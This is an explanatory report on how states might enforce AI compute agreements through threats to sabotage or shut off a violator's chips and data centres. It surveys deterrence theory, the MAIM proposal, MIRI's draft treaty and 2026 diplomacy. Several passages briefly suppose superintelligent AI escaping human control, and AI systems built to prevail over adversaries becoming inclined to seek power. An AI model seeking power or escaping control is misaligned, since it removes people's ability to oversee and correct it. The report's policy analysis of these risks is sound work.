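# Enforcing AI compute agreements by threatening to disable violators' computing power

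## Why compute agreements need enforcement, and what deterrence requires

Compute is the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The word can also mean the number of arithmetic operations those machines perform. A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit, register or monitor AI compute, usually to slow or prevent the building of systems that the parties consider too dangerous. States have not yet concluded one, but writers have argued for several years about how states could enforce it. One answer is to threaten a violator's compute with sabotage, armed attack or a remote shut-off built into the chips.

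Whether such a threat could sustain an agreement depends partly on chips and partly on how deterrence works. Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening a response to it.

### Why states would limit compute

AI developers use data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has a copy can send it across a border. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that follow from this. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, which draws a great deal of power. A government or a seller can keep chips away from a particular user, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. A small number of companies dominate several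 steps of chip production, including design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

An inspector can count chips to estimate what their owner could train. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but in practice runs at 40 per cent of that rate, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A hundred thousand chips do the same work in ten days. A limit on the number of chips in one place therefore sets a minimum time for a forbidden training run, at least if the owner cannot link several sites. Other states have that long to notice the run and respond.

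A compute agreement might cap the operations in a single training run, the chips in a single data centre, or the total number of chips a country may own. It might also require owners to register chips and report every sale and transfer. The parties would need some form of verification, or ways to check that others are complying, such as inspections, readings of power use, or reports from the chips. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

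Compute is still an imperfect basis for an agreement. A company can rent computing power in another country without owning any chips, so a register of chips by location will not show who is using them. The supply chain may also spread out as more countries learn to make advanced chips. A more serious problem is that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. A cap that keeps dangerous systems out of reach one year may not do so a few years later, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

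Suppose, though, that two states have agreed on a cap. If AI above the cap brings military and economic power, each state does best when it alone breaks the cap and worst when it alone keeps it. Both prefer shared restraint to an open race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains by breaking the cap whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. Restraint by one state alone doesn't solve this problem, which is why *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for people who want a slowdown for reasons such as lost jobs, covers both the game theory of a one-sided slowdown and methods of verification.

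A government that mainly fears losing control of the technology would rank the outcomes differently. It would build the forbidden system only if it suspected that its rival was doing so, which makes the game a stag hunt. Good verification might be enough to reassure such a government, but one that wants the system for its own sake will need some further reason to stop, even after inspectors have caught it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of government they are dealing with, and the same government may change from one kind to the other.

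Treaties often rely on reciprocity to give each party a further reason to comply, since a party that breaks the limit can expect the others to stop observing it too. Reciprocity works well when a cheater's lead builds slowly, but badly when the breakout time (the period between a breach and an advantage that others can no longer reverse) is short. Sanctions take months or years to hurt, and a rival that resumes its own programme starts from behind. These delays explain the interest in a response that acts directly on the violator's compute.

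### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are among the signatories of a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on compute. The main multilateral texts of autumn 2026 are declarations, and they set no limit either. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It gives no compute figure for these thresholds and proposes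 no response to a crossing beyond convening states. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is more detailed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the statement remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The United States and China are again missing. The signatories promise a common framework for testing models, shared reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The published versions differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the matters that need immediate results,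 but the Canadian text omits the word from the same sentence.

In one clause of the Paris Call, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations, including during training. But the clause covers operations "within their control", so the company controls the shutdown and no foreign government can trigger it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. That is a fair description of its enforcement, since the text contains no penalty.

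Any serious compute limit would need the agreement of the United States and China, which so far have only agreed to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists the same two items as the White House, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In the literature on compute agreements, superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as it does in the rest of this report. An incident channel would be useful in a crisis over a suspected breach, but it does not oblige either side to limit anything.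 Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs.

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that reasons this way would find it hard to accept a cap on its own compute.

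Existing limits on compute are rules that one state imposes on another. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to computing power that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. China has not consented to these rules, and they do not restrict American compute.

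Pressure for something more is growing, some of it from inside the industry. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if risks outran human oversight. Threats to disable a violator's compute are mostly proposals. David Abecassis examined them in *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and left the question for later work.

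### How deterrence works

Every deterrent threat has a red line, the act or threshold meant to trigger the response. Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. Abecassis illustrates denial with arming an ally, which makes an invasion harder, and punishment with economic sanctions, which leave the invader poorer whether or not the invasion goes well.

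A rough formula shows how the two fit together. Let G be what the violator gains from a successful breach, d the probability that the response makes the breach fail, C the cost of punishment and r the probability that punishment comes. A violator that gets nothing from a failed breach, and that simply weighs expected gains against expected costs, will go ahead when

(1 − d) × G > r × C

Denial raises d and punishment raises C. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 100, the punishment is 40 and there is an even chance that the punishment comes. The threat then deters only if the breach fails more than 80 per cent of the time. If the prize is 1,000, the breach must fail more than 98 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement about threats to compute is over how large the prize is and how close an attack can come to ensuring that the breach fails.

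Disabling a violator's compute can be both denial and punishment. Wrecking the data centre that runs a forbidden project is denial, because it stops or slows the project. But the same building may have cost billions and may also serve hospitals and banks, so losing it is a punishment whatever happens to the project. An attack on the national power grid would be mainly punishment. Abecassis, citing *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, an American scholar of deterrence, notes that strategists often regard credible denial as more stable and less escalatory than punishment. But if denial can only delay a project, it may be too weak to deter, and a government in that position will be tempted to turn to punishment.

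A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes that the deterrer has the means to carry it out and is willing to do so despite the harm to itself. Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, is the best-known attempt to meet both conditions. It depends on a secure second strike. Each side keeps part of its arsenal where a surprise attack cannot destroy it, chiefly in submarines at sea, so an attacker knows that even a very successful first strike will bring ruinous retaliation. Neither side then gains by shooting first when tension is high, a condition that strategists call crisis stability.

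MAD is a pure form of deterrence by punishment, since retaliation does nothing to undo the first strike. Its known weakness is that a government has little to gain from firing back once the missiles have landed, so the threat rests on the fear that it would do so anyway. Threats to compute have a different problem, because they have a deadline that nuclear threats do not. Nuclear retaliation can come after the forbidden act and still be terrible. An attack on a data centre has to come before the violator completes what it is building, and a violator that reached superintelligence might be able to block any retaliation.

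### Threats without a treaty and threats behind one

Discussions of this subject often merge two ideas. The first is that a state can threaten its rivals' AI projects without a treaty, because it regards those projects as a danger to itself. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, describes a standoff of this sort, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The second is that a group of states can agree on limits and then threaten force against whoever breaks them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for such an agreement in a 2023 *TIME* article. He wanted an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

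A strike on computing power might be physically the same with or without a treaty, but the circumstances would differ. Without a treaty, each government sets its own red line, may keep it vague, and has to rely on spies to learn whether anyone has crossed it. A treaty can supply an agreed numerical limit, a right of inspection and a procedure for complaints, so that force comes after several other steps. Onlookers would also judge the strike as enforcement of a rule that the violator had accepted. That advantage disappears when the target never signed, and Yudkowsky's proposal applies to countries outside the agreement too. For a state that stayed out, a threat backed by a treaty looks much like one made without it. Threats made without a treaty can also lead to one, if fear of sabotage pushes rivals to negotiate.

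### Seven conditions

Both ideas borrow a theory that developed around military aggression between states. *What Deters and Why*, a report for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, is about deterring such aggression. Abecassis draws on Mazarr's work and uses Taiwan to illustrate the parts of a deterrent threat. The United States, often with allies, wants to deter China. The unwanted action is a large-scale military attack on the island, and the red line is the start of such an attack. The threat consists of possible American military intervention and severe economic consequences, which are meant to outweigh the gains from taking Taiwan in China's view. The United States leaves the red line implicit, under a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

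From this framework Abecassis derives seven conditions for successful deterrence. Each raises its own question about compute.

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Could a state build superintelligence while staying under the cap?
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line. Would other states see a hidden data centre or a forbidden training run in time to act?
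3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly. Is there a rule that rival governments would read in the same way?
4. The deterrer's capability is credible. Could an attack stop the violator's project, or would it only cause a delay?
5. The deterrer's will is credible. Would a government really strike the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival?
6. The threatened cost is greater than the potential net gains. What loss could outweigh the power that superintelligence might bring?
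7. The deterred party responds sufficiently to costs and benefits. Do governments, and the companies that build AI, make decisions in that way?

Deterring an invasion of Taiwan meets the early conditions fairly well. The red line is the invasion itself, and a fleet crossing the strait is hard to miss. Even there, Abecassis points to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that none of them seems to justify a response. Compute is a harder case because the red line is a cap on chips or operations, which is only a proxy for the kind of AI that other states fear. The seventh condition requires only that a government take consequences into account to some extent, and a government can do that and still attack. Japan's leaders in 1941 knew that war with the United States was dangerous but judged their other options to be worse.

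The list also assumes that each side knows whom it is dealing with, and it has no separate entry for attribution, which means being confident enough about who carried out an act to respond to it. Attribution would be the first requirement after a secret training run in a third country or an unexplained fire at a data centre.

Abecassis concludes that a red line around advanced AI research would come too late and be too hard to monitor, and proposes drawing it earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. This would delay some of AI's benefits. An earlier line helps with the second and third conditions, because factories and large buildings are easier to watch than research, but it probably makes the fifth harder to meet. The activity that crosses an earlier line is more ordinary, so a rival may not believe a government that threatens war over a warehouse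 of chips.

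## The case for deterrence by mutual threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would sabotage a rival's project if it came close to superintelligence, and that because every government can foresee this, each has a reason not to start one. This form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs neither a treaty nor a cap on chips. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

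"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a voluntary moratorium would fail, because militaries want the same capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper also rejects a crash programme in which one country builds superintelligence first and then dictates terms to everyone else, because rivals would see the programme coming and attack it. It proposes MAIM as an alternative to both, and argues that MAIM could eventually lead to agreements that states would keep.

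### Why a rival's project threatens survival

The danger is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 artificial ones, each as good as the best humans and working 100 times as fast. Taken literally, that is 50,000 times as much research labour, although the experiments would still need chips and time. A lead of a few months at the start could become too large for anyone to close.

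If the leading state keeps control of the AI it builds, it may be able to overpower other states. Hendrycks gives the examples of AI that helps locate nuclear submarines and AI that designs a missile defence able to stop a retaliatory strike. Either would undo the secure second strike on which nuclear deterrence depends. If the leading state loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including its makers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have a motive to intervene even without knowing which outcome to expect, because both are bad for them.

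Governments disagree about whether superintelligent AI would escape human control, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require them to settle the question. A government that thinks the technology can be controlled should fear a rival's project at least as much as one that thinks it can't, because the rival could use the AI against it. Both governments do have to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near.

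Reassurance from the leading state would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. They answer critics who doubt that governments will look so far ahead by pointing out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it. That answers the doubt about preparation, but a head of government would still have to order the attack.

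### Why each side expects sabotage to succeed

A motive for sabotage deters rivals only if the sabotage is likely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it currently is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

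Hendrycks and colleagues argue that moving a government's project underground to protect it would add years to construction and divert money from chips, that cooling a very large computer below ground is a hard engineering problem, and that insiders and hackers could still get at it. Rivals could also interfere during the digging. Keeping the project secret looks no easier because, as Hendrycks remarked in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing.

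Each state holds back because it expects sabotage to defeat its own bid for dominance. This is mainly deterrence by denial. The prize, power over every other state, may be enormous, so deterrence depends almost entirely on how likely sabotage is to prevent a state from winning it. Critics dispute that likelihood.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder that runs from spying to war. The lowest rung is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building, how far along the project is and where the work is happening. This does no damage, and states already do it.

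The next option is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a project so that the finished system performs poorly. The victim may not know that anyone interfered. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is the usual precedent. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation, but a victim that blames bad luck will try again.

Overt cyberattacks are the third rung. The attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply so plainly that the victim cannot mistake it for an accident, and the attack therefore also serves as a warning. Physical attacks on data centres are the next rung. The paper includes them because some leaders might judge a strike less dangerous than a rival's superintelligence, but Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" in the interview, since cutting off the electricity would be enough. An appendix says that the paper does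 not advocate attacks on AI projects.

The top rung of the ladder is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes this end of the ladder more bluntly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Delaney's list includes the assassination of researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure or the power grid, with each step much less likely than the one before.

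An escalation ladder makes threats more credible because it gives the threatened state options short of war. More people would believe a government that threatened a cyberattack over a training run than one that threatened a missile strike. Each step also shows the other side how seriously its rival takes the matter while there is still time to negotiate.

### Keeping the standoff steady

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default, the situation that states will fall into whether or not anyone plans it. It also argues that states will have to work to keep MAIM stable. Several of its proposals are meant to stop a sabotage campaign from turning into a war, and others to help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

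Hendrycks and Khoja first want states to declare their escalation ladders in advance. If both sides know that a bid for superintelligence will bring a cyberattack on the data centre, the victim is less likely to mistake that attack for the start of a general war. They would also attach the heaviest threats to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, so that even a determined rival has a reason to choose a safer one. Critics object that recursion makes a poor red line because it has no clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works with vague red lines.

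They would also put large data centres in remote places, following "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than populations. Distance from cities limits the deaths from a physical strike. Hendrycks said in the interview that if a power plant serves both a data centre and a city, an attacker cannot cut power to the data centre without also harming the city. A separate supply lets the attacker confine the damage to the AI project.

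Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states agree not to protect their AI projects too well. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defences. Both countries were safer if both stayed vulnerable, because a country with good defences might think it could strike first and survive retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. By the same reasoning, a state that buries its data centres and seals its networks takes away its rivals' milder options, leaving them to choose between accepting its dominance and using missiles.

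In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks concluded that AI companies should secure their systems against terrorists and disloyal employees. He thought the highest standard, security against the most capable states, matters much less and would cost a great deal. Delaney goes further and lists staying below that standard among the policies a supporter of MAIM should favour.

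Any government would find it hard to accept leaving its models open to sabotage, because the same weakness may let a rival steal them. Theft does have one benefit for the standoff, since a country whose best work is constantly stolen cannot get far ahead, but ministers would struggle to defend that in public. Compliance with the ABM Treaty was also easier to check. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites that satellites can see, whereas an outsider cannot readily tell how well a company has secured its software.

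Deterrence works only on actors with something to lose, and a terrorist group may have nothing that a state can threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want governments to track every high-end AI chip and stop smuggling, much as they try to do with fissile material. Hendrycks's commentary lists several methods: ownership records, cameras that reveal tampering, physical inspections, proof that owners have destroyed obsolete chips, and security features on the chips themselves, such as geolocation, which lets a chip report roughly where it is. Some of these features need only a software update.

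Hendrycks's paper concentrates on denying large amounts of compute to rogue states and non-state groups, which it separates from any attempt to keep chips away from great powers. Washington and Beijing could agree on this goal because neither would have to give anything up. The tracking would not limit either country's compute, but it would create much of the record-keeping that a compute agreement between them would need.

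Inspections would help governments decide when sabotage is justified. A data centre that serves a chatbot to the public may look similar from outside to one where AI is autonomously developing better AI, and a state that relied on spies alone might attack the wrong building. The paper's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

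But an inspector who can see enough to rule out a forbidden project can also see trade secrets and military work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine code and activity on the site and report only whether the facility is complying. In the strictest version, the report is a single bit, yes or no, which is too little information to leak a design. They call this speculative. Each side would also have to trust the inspecting system, and neither is likely to trust one built by the other.

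Neither treaty used as a model for MAIM has lasted between its leading members. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. Still, the ABM Treaty limited missile defence for thirty years, far longer than MAIM would need to last, because MAIM's proponents do not expect the standoff to continue for decades.

### From threats to agreements

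Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not build verification systems out of goodwill, and that wary rivals will not accept a halt that nobody can enforce. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept verification. A government that can disable its rival's project can demand to inspect it, and the rival may agree rather than risk sabotage.

With inspectors in place, states could agree on finer limits, set earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and disable whatever crossed them. Spies can perhaps detect an all-out race for superintelligence, but they could not police a rule about which experiments are allowed. The minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues also raise the possibility of joint off-switches, which would give more than one state the power to halt a project.

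The proposal does not rule out superintelligence for ever. It allows that states might one day attempt a recursion slowly, under multilateral supervision and without the pressure of a race. Hendrycks said in the interview that this would come much later and would require a clear sharing of the benefits. Until then, rivals could go on competing in robotics, drones and chip-making.

This sequence makes MAIM relevant to compute agreements, and it is plausible but incomplete. The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their missiles until each could destroy the other. But the threat that gives a rival a reason to accept inspection also gives it a reason to hide its data centres, because declaring them reveals where to attack. A rival will prefer inspection only if hiding is difficult and it can count on being left alone once it passes. Hendrycks and colleagues spend more effort on making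 the threat believable than on meeting that second condition.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if a rival ignored the threats and raced on. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to talk or admit inspectors would give other states strong evidence of what it intended. They could then justify "sober next steps", which presumably means the upper rungs of the ladder. Deterrence would have failed by that point, and MAIM would serve only to slow the rival and prepare for a confrontation.

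### Preemption, not retaliation

Many critics have pointed out that MAIM does not match MAD, since no AI project has the equivalent of submarines waiting at sea and a saboteur may never be identified. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they chose the parallel to help readers, and that their argument rests on features of AI rather than on the likeness to MAD. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

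This reading weakens several objections. A state that sabotages a project in time does not need weapons that could survive a superintelligent opponent. Proponents also argue that it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because a developer who expects the project to fail has a reason to hold back regardless of who would sabotage it. Attribution matters more when a treaty has to justify its enforcement, and critics argue that it matters for MAIM as well.

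A threat of preemptive sabotage is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because carrying it out prevents the outcome that the saboteur fears.

This reply depends on treating sabotage as preemption rather than prevention. Strategists usually use "preemption" for a strike against an attack that is about to happen and "prevention" for a strike against a more distant danger. Preemption is far easier to justify under international law. The original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while the later essay prefers "preemption" and describes a rival's superintelligence as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja need the later term because they defend sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance. The closer the project is to success when the attack comes, the better the term fits, but an attacker that wants to be sure of stopping the project will want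 to act early.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney gives separate names to two claims that people often conflate in this debate, both of which the original paper defended. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that rivals will block any one country from building superintelligence by itself. Normative MAIM is the judgement that this standoff is the safest realistic path and that people should try to bring it about.

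Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely). The second is that, given the first, China delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent). The third is that, given the first two, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (also about 60 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly 25 per cent.

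These figures are one researcher's guesses. The first two premises together come to 42 per cent, so by Delaney's own reckoning damaging sabotage is more likely than a standoff that holds. The difference, about 17 per cent, is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not give way. The calculation also leaves out one way deterrence could succeed. If American leaders foresaw the sabotage and never began to race, there would be no attack, so the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked perfectly.

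The paper's abstract presents MAIM as a description of where the AI superpowers already stand, but in the interview that Frazier and colleagues published the same month, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China already thought this way. The second version is easier to defend, because a threat that the other side has not yet thought of cannot be deterring anyone.

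A commenter on Hendrycks's LessWrong commentary complained that the paper presents a desired outcome as inevitable in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is logically fair, but deterrence depends partly on expectations, and persuading governments that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance can make such a bid less attractive. It could also lead a government determined to win to start building bunkers instead.

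One can therefore accept the forecast and reject the recommendation. Delaney notes that someone who prefers an American victory to a standoff should strengthen data centres now, spread training across many sites and commit the United States to severe retaliation. Someone who prefers the standoff should do almost the reverse. Which outcome is better depends on three questions outside deterrence theory: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

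Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would make rivals fearful and prone to miscalculate with or without the MAIM label. Measures such as declared escalation ladders and inspections are meant to improve on that default. If sabotage is coming anyway, as they argue, critics have to show that these measures would make it worse. But talk of sabotage may help to create a danger that did not exist if they are wrong about that.

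### Support from opponents of a race

Some of the support for MAIM comes from people who were studying a different question. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude that it is not in any country's interest to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They consider deterrence as one way to stop a rival from racing.

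The argument for deterrence uses a table of payoffs that changes as the argument develops. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of a race | Payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| This state races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This state holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

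The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a shared race because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring domination, partly because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. They raise the value of shared restraint because deterrence and cooperation would both reduce the dangers. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

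The last row of the table does not change, which understates the case for MAIM. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0 because it is at the winner's mercy, but it would not be if it could wreck the rival's project. Suppose that effective sabotage raises this payoff to 2 and cuts the payoff from racing alone to 1. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other. It yields 5 rather than 1 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. These payoffs require sabotage to work without much loss to the state that carries it out, and if it starts a war, 2 is far too high.

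Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the standoff could last. Sabotage can stop a project that needs many chips concentrated in a known place. It does much less to stop the development of better algorithms, better chips, or better methods of training one system across many scattered sites. As these improvements accumulate, developers will at some point be able to build systems more capable than today's best without a giant data centre, leaving no obvious target. Deterrence is therefore more likely to slow progress than to halt it.

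Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a temporary measure that should hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Those years could be valuable if researchers used them to make AI systems safer and governments used them to negotiate. But the delay would be worth little if the threats behind it also undermined the negotiations, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously.

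The two philosophers also worry that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it, and there may always be one that does not. MAIM could also encourage states to build AI systems designed to prevail over an adversary, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power, although the extra time could help researchers prevent this. A race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say whether that risk is higher or lower under deterrence. They recommend international cooperation without reservation but are undecided on whether states should pursue deterrence.

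## The case for a treaty on chips and data centres, backed by force or built-in shut-off

MIRI, the Californian research organisation, also wants governments to be ready to attack AI projects, but in support of a treaty. The parties would limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips in a building, and would set the limits well below the scale at which they expect AI to become dangerous.

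### Yudkowsky's moratorium

Yudkowsky brought this position to a wide audience with his article in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter released the same day asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. States would close the largest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use in a training run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

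Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it, and most of the proposal follows from that premise. He wrote that nuclear-armed members of the agreement should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Someone who accepts his premise will see a war over a data centre as the lesser evil. The choice is harder for someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred, since a strike on a nuclear power might carry a similar risk of catastrophe.

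Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. Two days later he added a note saying that he meant conventional strikes, that the nuclear risk came from the other side's retaliation, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

The note also argues for announcing the threat. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China believe a large Russian cluster could kill everyone, and that Russia has promised to answer any strike with nuclear weapons. If the allies would strike anyway, Russia needs to know that before it builds. Otherwise it may go ahead, expecting them to back down, and both sides will end up in a war neither wanted. This holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, because Russia's safety depends on what they will do. It is a good argument against the kind of ambiguity the United States maintains over Taiwan. But a government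 that doubts the danger will struggle to convince anyone that it would risk its own cities, however clearly it announces the threat.

Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance prepared to strike a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

### Why the red line should come early

Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that MAIM's proposed red line, fully autonomous AI research, comes too late. A company whose AI can already write ordinary software unaided might cross that line just by assigning the AI to work on its own successor. Other states would have very little time to notice and respond.

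Drawing the line slightly earlier, at AI that is merely capable of such research, would not help much. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, but its developers cannot predict how much better, and they may find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Abecassis also thinks the case for MAIM is partly circular. Its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals admit inspectors, but a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat until the inspectors are there. It could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a rival's power stations. Abecassis calls this blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and says it appears to be unprecedented. A red line on chip factories and data centres avoids the circularity, at least for the largest ones, because other states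 can see them without permission.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text, accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the thresholds of the November 2025 text.

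The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may use at most 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Many existing models are free to download, so the parties cannot stop people from using them, but they can try to prevent large improvements.

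These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

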